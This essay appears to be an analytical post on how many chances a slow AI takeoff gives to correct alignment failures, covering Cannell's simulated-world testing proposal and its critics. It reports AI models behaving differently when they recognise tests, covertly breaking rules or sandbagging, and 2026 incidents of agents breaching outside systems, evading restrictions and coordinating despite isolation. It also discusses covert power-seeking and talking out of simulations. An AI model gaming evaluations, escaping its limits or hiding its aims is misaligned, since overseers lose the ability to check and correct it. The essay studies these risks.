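A failure gives people a chance to correct a mistake only if they survive it, notice it, work out its cause, and act on what they learned before anyone deploys the next system. A slow takeoff doesn't help with a failure that nobody survives, but it makes other failures somewhat easier to notice and gives people more time to work out the cause and act on it.

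### Counting the chances

The simplest estimate is

number of chances = length of takeoff / time for one correction cycle

where a cycle runs from one system to a corrected successor. If a cycle takes four months, a four-year takeoff has room for 12 of them and a one-month takeoff has room for none. Suppose each cycle has a probability p of solving the problem for good. If the cycles are independent, then

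chance that all n fail = (1 − p)^n

If each cycle has a 20 percent chance of correcting a mistake, independent of the others, the chance that twelve cycles in a row all fail is only about 7 percent.

The cycles may not be independent, because the same thing could defeat all of them. For example, an AI might behave well whenever it is being tested, so that every test gives the same false result. Say there is a 30 percent chance of a blind spot like this. If there is no blind spot, let each cycle succeed with probability 2/7, so that the first cycle still has a 20 percent chance overall. Then

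chance that all n fail = 0.3 + 0.7 × (5/7)^n

| Length of takeoff | Complete cycles | All fail, if independent | All fail, if there may be a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 months | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 year | 3 | 51% | 56% |
| 4 years | 12 | 7% | 31% |
| 10 years | 30 | 0.1% | 30% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Each extra year helps a lot if failures are independent, but if they may share a cause, extra time stops helping after about a dozen cycles. Developers would then do better to look for a cause they have missed.

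The formula also assumes that people survive every failure. Let q be the chance that a cycle ends in a disaster with no next cycle. Given unlimited time, the chance that the solution comes before the disaster is

p / (p + q)

With p at 20 percent and q at 2 percent, that limit is 91 percent, however long takeoff lasts. Halving q raises it to 95 percent. Making failures harmless can therefore help more than lengthening takeoff, and Cannell has a proposal for making them harmless.

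### Raising an AI inside a game

Cannell describes simboxes at length in his 2022 post *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*. He compares them to the simulations engineers use to test cars and nuclear weapons. The simplest would be a text adventure run by a language model, in which the AI types its actions and reads the results. Later ones would look like Minecraft, and the most advanced would be realistic fantasy worlds. An AI would be born in the world knowing nothing, grow up among other agents, and have to compete and cooperate with them to survive.

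The largest tests end when one agent acquires enough magical power to rule the world. It can then either keep the power at the other agents' expense or die to bring them all back to life and give them lasting power. The test is meant to show what an AI does once it no longer needs anyone's goodwill, and nobody could safely run it in reality.

Panels of human judges would score how far each agent acts as the others would want it to. Developers would train narrower AI systems to predict these scores, allowing far more tests than people have time to watch. The judges could also read the agents' thoughts. The scores would never go back into the simulation, so the agents couldn't learn to please the judges. As a further check, Cannell suggests copying the losing agents out of several simulations and asking them which winner's world they would like to live in.

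He wants the agents to know nothing about computers or simulations, partly so that they can't plan an escape. He argues that knowledge matters more than talent here, since a von Neumann or an Einstein raised in a village around 400 BCE would at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more likely a farmer. In the agents' world, magic replaces technology. It gives clever agents hard puzzles to solve, and its spells can correspond to nuclear weapons or mind uploading without leading the agents to suspect that their world runs on a computer.

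The other reason for the secrecy is that agents who know of the test might behave well in order to pass it. Cannell worries more about religion than about agents discovering the simulation. An agent that expects a god to judge it after death has a selfish reason to be kind, so the test's judges can't tell whether it is altruistic. He would prefer a world without such beliefs, or one whose gods reward something unrelated to altruism. Aztec religion comes close to the latter, since it reserved a paradise for people who drowned, were struck by lightning or died of particular diseases.

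Brain-like AI suits this plan because Cannell thinks a general learner's character depends mostly on the data it learns from, which developers can control completely in a simulated world. He also thinks evolution has shown how to make such a learner care about others. In his design, the young agent first seeks "empowerment", meaning control over its own future, because that drives it to learn. As it learns, it builds models of what other agents want, which developers then find inside its network and connect to its own goals. He thinks the brain does something similar, using crude innate detectors, such as the one for faces, to help find the better versions it learns later. An agent that becomes altruistic too early may learn badly, but if the change comes too late, the agent may already be powerful and selfish.

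A childhood seems far too long for a test, but copies can share one. Cannell describes 100 copies of an agent living in 100 separate worlds and pooling what they learn. Thirty years of experience then takes

30 years / 100 = 0.3 years

or just under four months, even if the worlds run no faster than ours. With 1,000 copies it takes 11 days. (To its neighbours, the agent would seem to grow up remarkably quickly.) He expects the extra cost to be about one training run, the final one outside the simulation, because developers have to do many experimental runs anyway.

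If testing AIs in simulations ("simboxes") works, developers could get many correction cycles out of even a one-year takeoff, and the failures would harm nobody outside the simulation. This would give developers much better chances to correct mistakes than slow growth alone. It doesn't depend on the brain being efficient, but developers would have to build simboxes before they build AGI outside one. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell called simulated testing his main hope for aligning AGI, but conceded that the world didn't seem to be coordinating on it.

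*Blog post review* (2022) describes the simbox approach as promising but expects it to fail by default, either because the computing will cost too much for its users to compete or because they will release an AGI after too little testing. Evolution may have spent half a billion years finding the genetic influences that make people altruistic, and developers might need a great many simboxes to find replacements by trial and error. Developers can save computing by having agents share nearly all of their minds, but this makes it hard to test many different sets of instincts.

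A commenter added that the test needs other inhabitants with human-like minds, which they expected nobody to have before uploading. I think this objection has weakened since 2022, because language models can now play human characters well enough for a long conversation, though they are less convincing as people who spend their whole lives in a village.

### Tests that an AI can recognise

Cannell himself writes that developers shouldn't test a moderately superhuman AI in a simulation if it has "digested much of our internet", because it might talk its way out and its knowledge that it could be in a simulation would spoil the test. This exception covers almost every leading AI system in 2026, since language models learn to write by reading much of the internet and so know about computers, simulations and AI safety tests.

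He could reply that simboxes are for testing designs, and that developers could train a second AI with the same design from scratch in a fantasy world. But he also says that the training environment matters more than the design. If so, the second AI's good behaviour would be rather weak evidence of how an AI with the same design would behave after training on the internet. This is also a problem for his case for human-like AI, because the training on human writing that is supposed to make AI resemble us also makes it unfit for his test.

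Developers test language models in mock workplaces and other staged situations, but the models may recognise that these are staged. A commenter on *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research* said the standard objection to simulated testing is that an AI could infer it is in a simulation and behave differently there. The commenter still thought it hugely important to find some way to test and improve safety methods repeatedly.

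There is evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. During one experimental training run, the share of cases in which the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if they thought they were being evaluated and more if they thought they weren't. Training against covert actions made them much rarer, but the researchers couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

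Recognition at this level doesn't make testing useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real situations and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If a is the share of tests it recognises, developers will see misbehaviour in

5% × (1 − a)

of their tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Failures seen in 1,000 tests | Failures in 1,000 real situations |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 50 |
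| 20.6% | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 5 | 50 |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 | 50 |

When a model recognises 20.6 percent of tests, developers still see most of the problem. They lose sight of it only when the model recognises nearly every test, and then all their correction cycles fail together because they share the same blind spot. The direction of the trend is more worrying than the figure itself, which may also be too low because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

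In a newer case, a group of OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR concluded in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Cannell's agents are supposed to go their whole lives without learning that a scorer exists.

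### Whether good conduct carries over

Even an AI that doesn't suspect it is in a simulation may behave well only because of the world it is tested in. A commenter under *A way to make solving alignment 10 000 times easier* asked what happens when a system tested in a world without programming enters one that has it. An AI that can edit its own code has options it lacked in the simulated world. Someone replied that the simulation could include a system of magic with a kind of programming. That would help, but the more the magic resembles software, the more likely a clever agent is to work out what a simulation is.

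How much a simulation reveals about an AI also depends on the size and wealth of the simulated world. According to *Blog post review*, a small village is probably enough to identify many kinds of psychopath, but seeing how an AI treats outsiders would require a larger society. An AI from a poor world might have modest ambitions only until it saw how much our world has to offer. If the simulated world seems to hold enormous resources, the AI may try to use them, and the developers would have to stop the simulation because they wouldn't have enough computing power to continue it.

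The reviewer also suspects that AI trained to be altruistic in the way humans are would pick up the human habit of trying to look altruistic. Such an AI might persuade people that their uploaded copies were faithful when something important was missing, and people would have no easy way to check.

Byrnes thinks learning algorithms may well converge on the brain's, but that goals need not converge. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* he writes that brain-like learning with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 wildly different sets of desires. The resulting AIs might all act alike for a while, because staying alive, learning and making allies help with almost any goal. This is a good objection to judging an AI by its everyday conduct. Cannell designed a final choice between power and self-sacrifice to tell such AIs apart. I think it is the cleverest part of his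 proposal, but it works only if the agent has never considered that the choice might be a test.

They also disagree about what the AI should care about. Cannell would have it maximise people's empowerment, since power over the future is useful whatever they want to do with it. Byrnes objects that such an AI wouldn't want people to spend their power on friendship or beauty, and might change their desires so that they never did. Cannell answers that developers could aim the AI at human empowerment in a particular year, such as 2048, so that it wouldn't care how people used their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would solve the specific problem he raised. To test the solution in a simbox, developers would have to run the simulation past its own 2048.

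Ruthenis worries that lessons may not carry over from one real system to the next. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* he imagines a researcher who correctly concludes that present AI is safe. Later the researcher removes some limitation of the design without noticing that the safety argument depended on it. The new system can plot, but nobody has tools to detect plotting, and everyone still believes that AI of this kind is harmless. The takeoff could have been arbitrarily slow up to that point. How likely such a change is depends on whether he is right that present AI is missing a piece of architecture, but this kind of mistake is familiar in engineering.

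Commenters under his post argued about how much we can learn from today's models. One pointed out that scientists worried about an alien invasion would be somewhat reassured if they captured an alien animal as clever as a chimpanzee and got it to follow instructions as reliably as a language model does. Ruthenis compared this to a tribe that adopts a puppy from a technologically advanced city, finds it loyal, and concludes that the city's rulers mean no harm. The commenter estimated that the evidence favors the view that AI could greatly speed up science without dangerous goals of its own by between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1, which would move someone from even odds to between 60 and 67 percent. That seems about right to me, and it is a modest gain from several years of studying the models.

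Another commenter put the chance of a huge catastrophe on the current course at 5 to 15 percent. He didn't go higher because he expected companies and society to deal with problems as they came up, and those solutions to work fairly well on the next generation of AI too. In terms of the model above, he thought p was high and blind spots were unlikely. This is probably the best reason for optimism about a gradual takeoff, and it concerns institutions and learning rather than chips.

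### When human level is already enough

A slow rise from human level to far beyond it helps developers correct mistakes only if human-level AI can't yet do irreversible harm. Ruthenis thinks a single AGI as able as a human genius could probably kill off humanity without improving itself. Developers would also run many copies of it. If he is right, takeoff is dangerous from the start, and its speed after that hardly matters.

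Cannell doubts this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He expects humanity to be very hard to wipe out with an engineered disease because biology is already so efficient, and he expects it to get harder every year as ordinary AI improves. He also thinks that even an AGI with bad goals would have little reason to try, because people are efficient general-purpose robots that the economy would still need long after AI had taken most of the better-paid intellectual work. That would protect people only until someone built cheaper robots, and it would protect them only as workers, which is less than most of us want.

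He adds that AGI with bad goals would probably seek power covertly. This makes a sudden massacre less likely, but it also leaves fewer chances to correct mistakes, because people can't correct a failure they haven't noticed. If an AI hides its aims for years, people will keep wrongly concluding that it is safe, even in a slow takeoff.

Cannell's most important reply is that an AI very much like an uploaded person need only be aligned about as well as people are. He calls perfect alignment a fool's errand in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* and says the target is to match the most altruistic humans. The comparison with people doesn't reassure Ruthenis, who points to the history of heresy and colonisation, in which people killed one another over differences in values that outsiders could barely see. *Blog post review* notes that Cannell's reply depends on controversial beliefs about how good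 people are, whether a few AGIs would come to dominate, and whether AGIs would cooperate against us.

I think the reply also leaves out the effect of copying. Suppose one mind in a hundred would seize power if it could. Among a million different people, about 10,000 would try and 990,000 might stop them. Among a million copies of one mind, there is a 99 percent chance that none would try and a 1 percent chance that all of them would. The expected number of dangerous minds is the same, but if the copies are dangerous, nobody in the group is left to resist. Human societies survive partly because people are flawed in different ways. Cannell's own account of chips makes copies more likely, since a GPU runs a thousand copies of one mind far more efficiently than a thousand different minds.

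Human-level AI could also help correct mistakes. A commenter under *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* calculated that cheap, well-aligned, human-level AI running 100 times faster than people could, within a year, do more safety research than has been done so far. The commenter also warned that even human-level AI probably poses serious alignment problems. Developers who wanted this help would have to trust the AI before they had fully worked out how to make it trustworthy, or else check its work very carefully.

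### A decline with nothing to correct

Cannell's main fear is that AI will gradually outcompete people economically. If AI does end humanity, he expects it to happen this way. AGI doesn't age, so it can be patient. He writes that you will probably die when you can no longer afford the technology that would keep you alive.

This kind of failure meets most of the conditions for a second chance. People would survive each stage, notice it in their wages, and have years to act, and economists would understand it well enough. But no single event would mark the time to stop, and at every stage some companies would make money by continuing. The 12 or 30 cycles in the table apply only if somebody identifies a failure and tries to correct it. If each step looks like ordinary business, people might not attempt a single correction during a ten-year takeoff.

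A commenter in the debate with Ruthenis thought the people who train today's models have no way to stop AI from pricing humans out of the economy, and called this the original threat "but a little slower". Unlike a foom, the slower version would leave time for political responses, such as taxes and wider ownership of AI companies. Whether governments would act in that time doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is.

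### What happened in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how well companies correct mistakes when AI is improving quickly but not explosively. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems on 11 to 13 July. That company disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations going back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

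These failures were survivable, and people noticed them. In OpenAI's case, they noticed about a week later, with the victim's help. But the failures were far from independent. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the July attack, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. If each agent had independently had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, only about 12 would be expected to do so.

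Both companies then slowed down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

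Despite the corrections, another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during training on 20 September, ten weeks after the July attack, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters reported later that month that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This was a success for testing, which caught the failure before the public had the model. By November, Epoch AI was testing the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision gave OpenAI a month or two. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI used that time to fix the cause or only the symptoms.

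The companies chose to pause in each of these cases, although they had the chips and energy to continue. Physical limits made that choice easier, because training a large model takes weeks and a company that stops for two weeks doesn't fall hopelessly behind. In a takeoff lasting days, a company could lose everything by pausing for that long, so its managers would be much less likely to agree to it. Slower growth therefore makes pausing less risky, but companies still have to choose to pause.

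Companies had also become less willing to promise such decisions in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic did pause some work that summer, so the change didn't mean it would never stop. But a rule of this kind ties the time available for corrections to the lead over the next company:

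number of chances ≈ lead over the nearest rival / time for one correction cycle

A company with a three-month lead will be overtaken if it pauses for four months to correct even one mistake. This holds whether takeoff lasts one year or ten, unless the companies agree to wait for each other or a government makes them.
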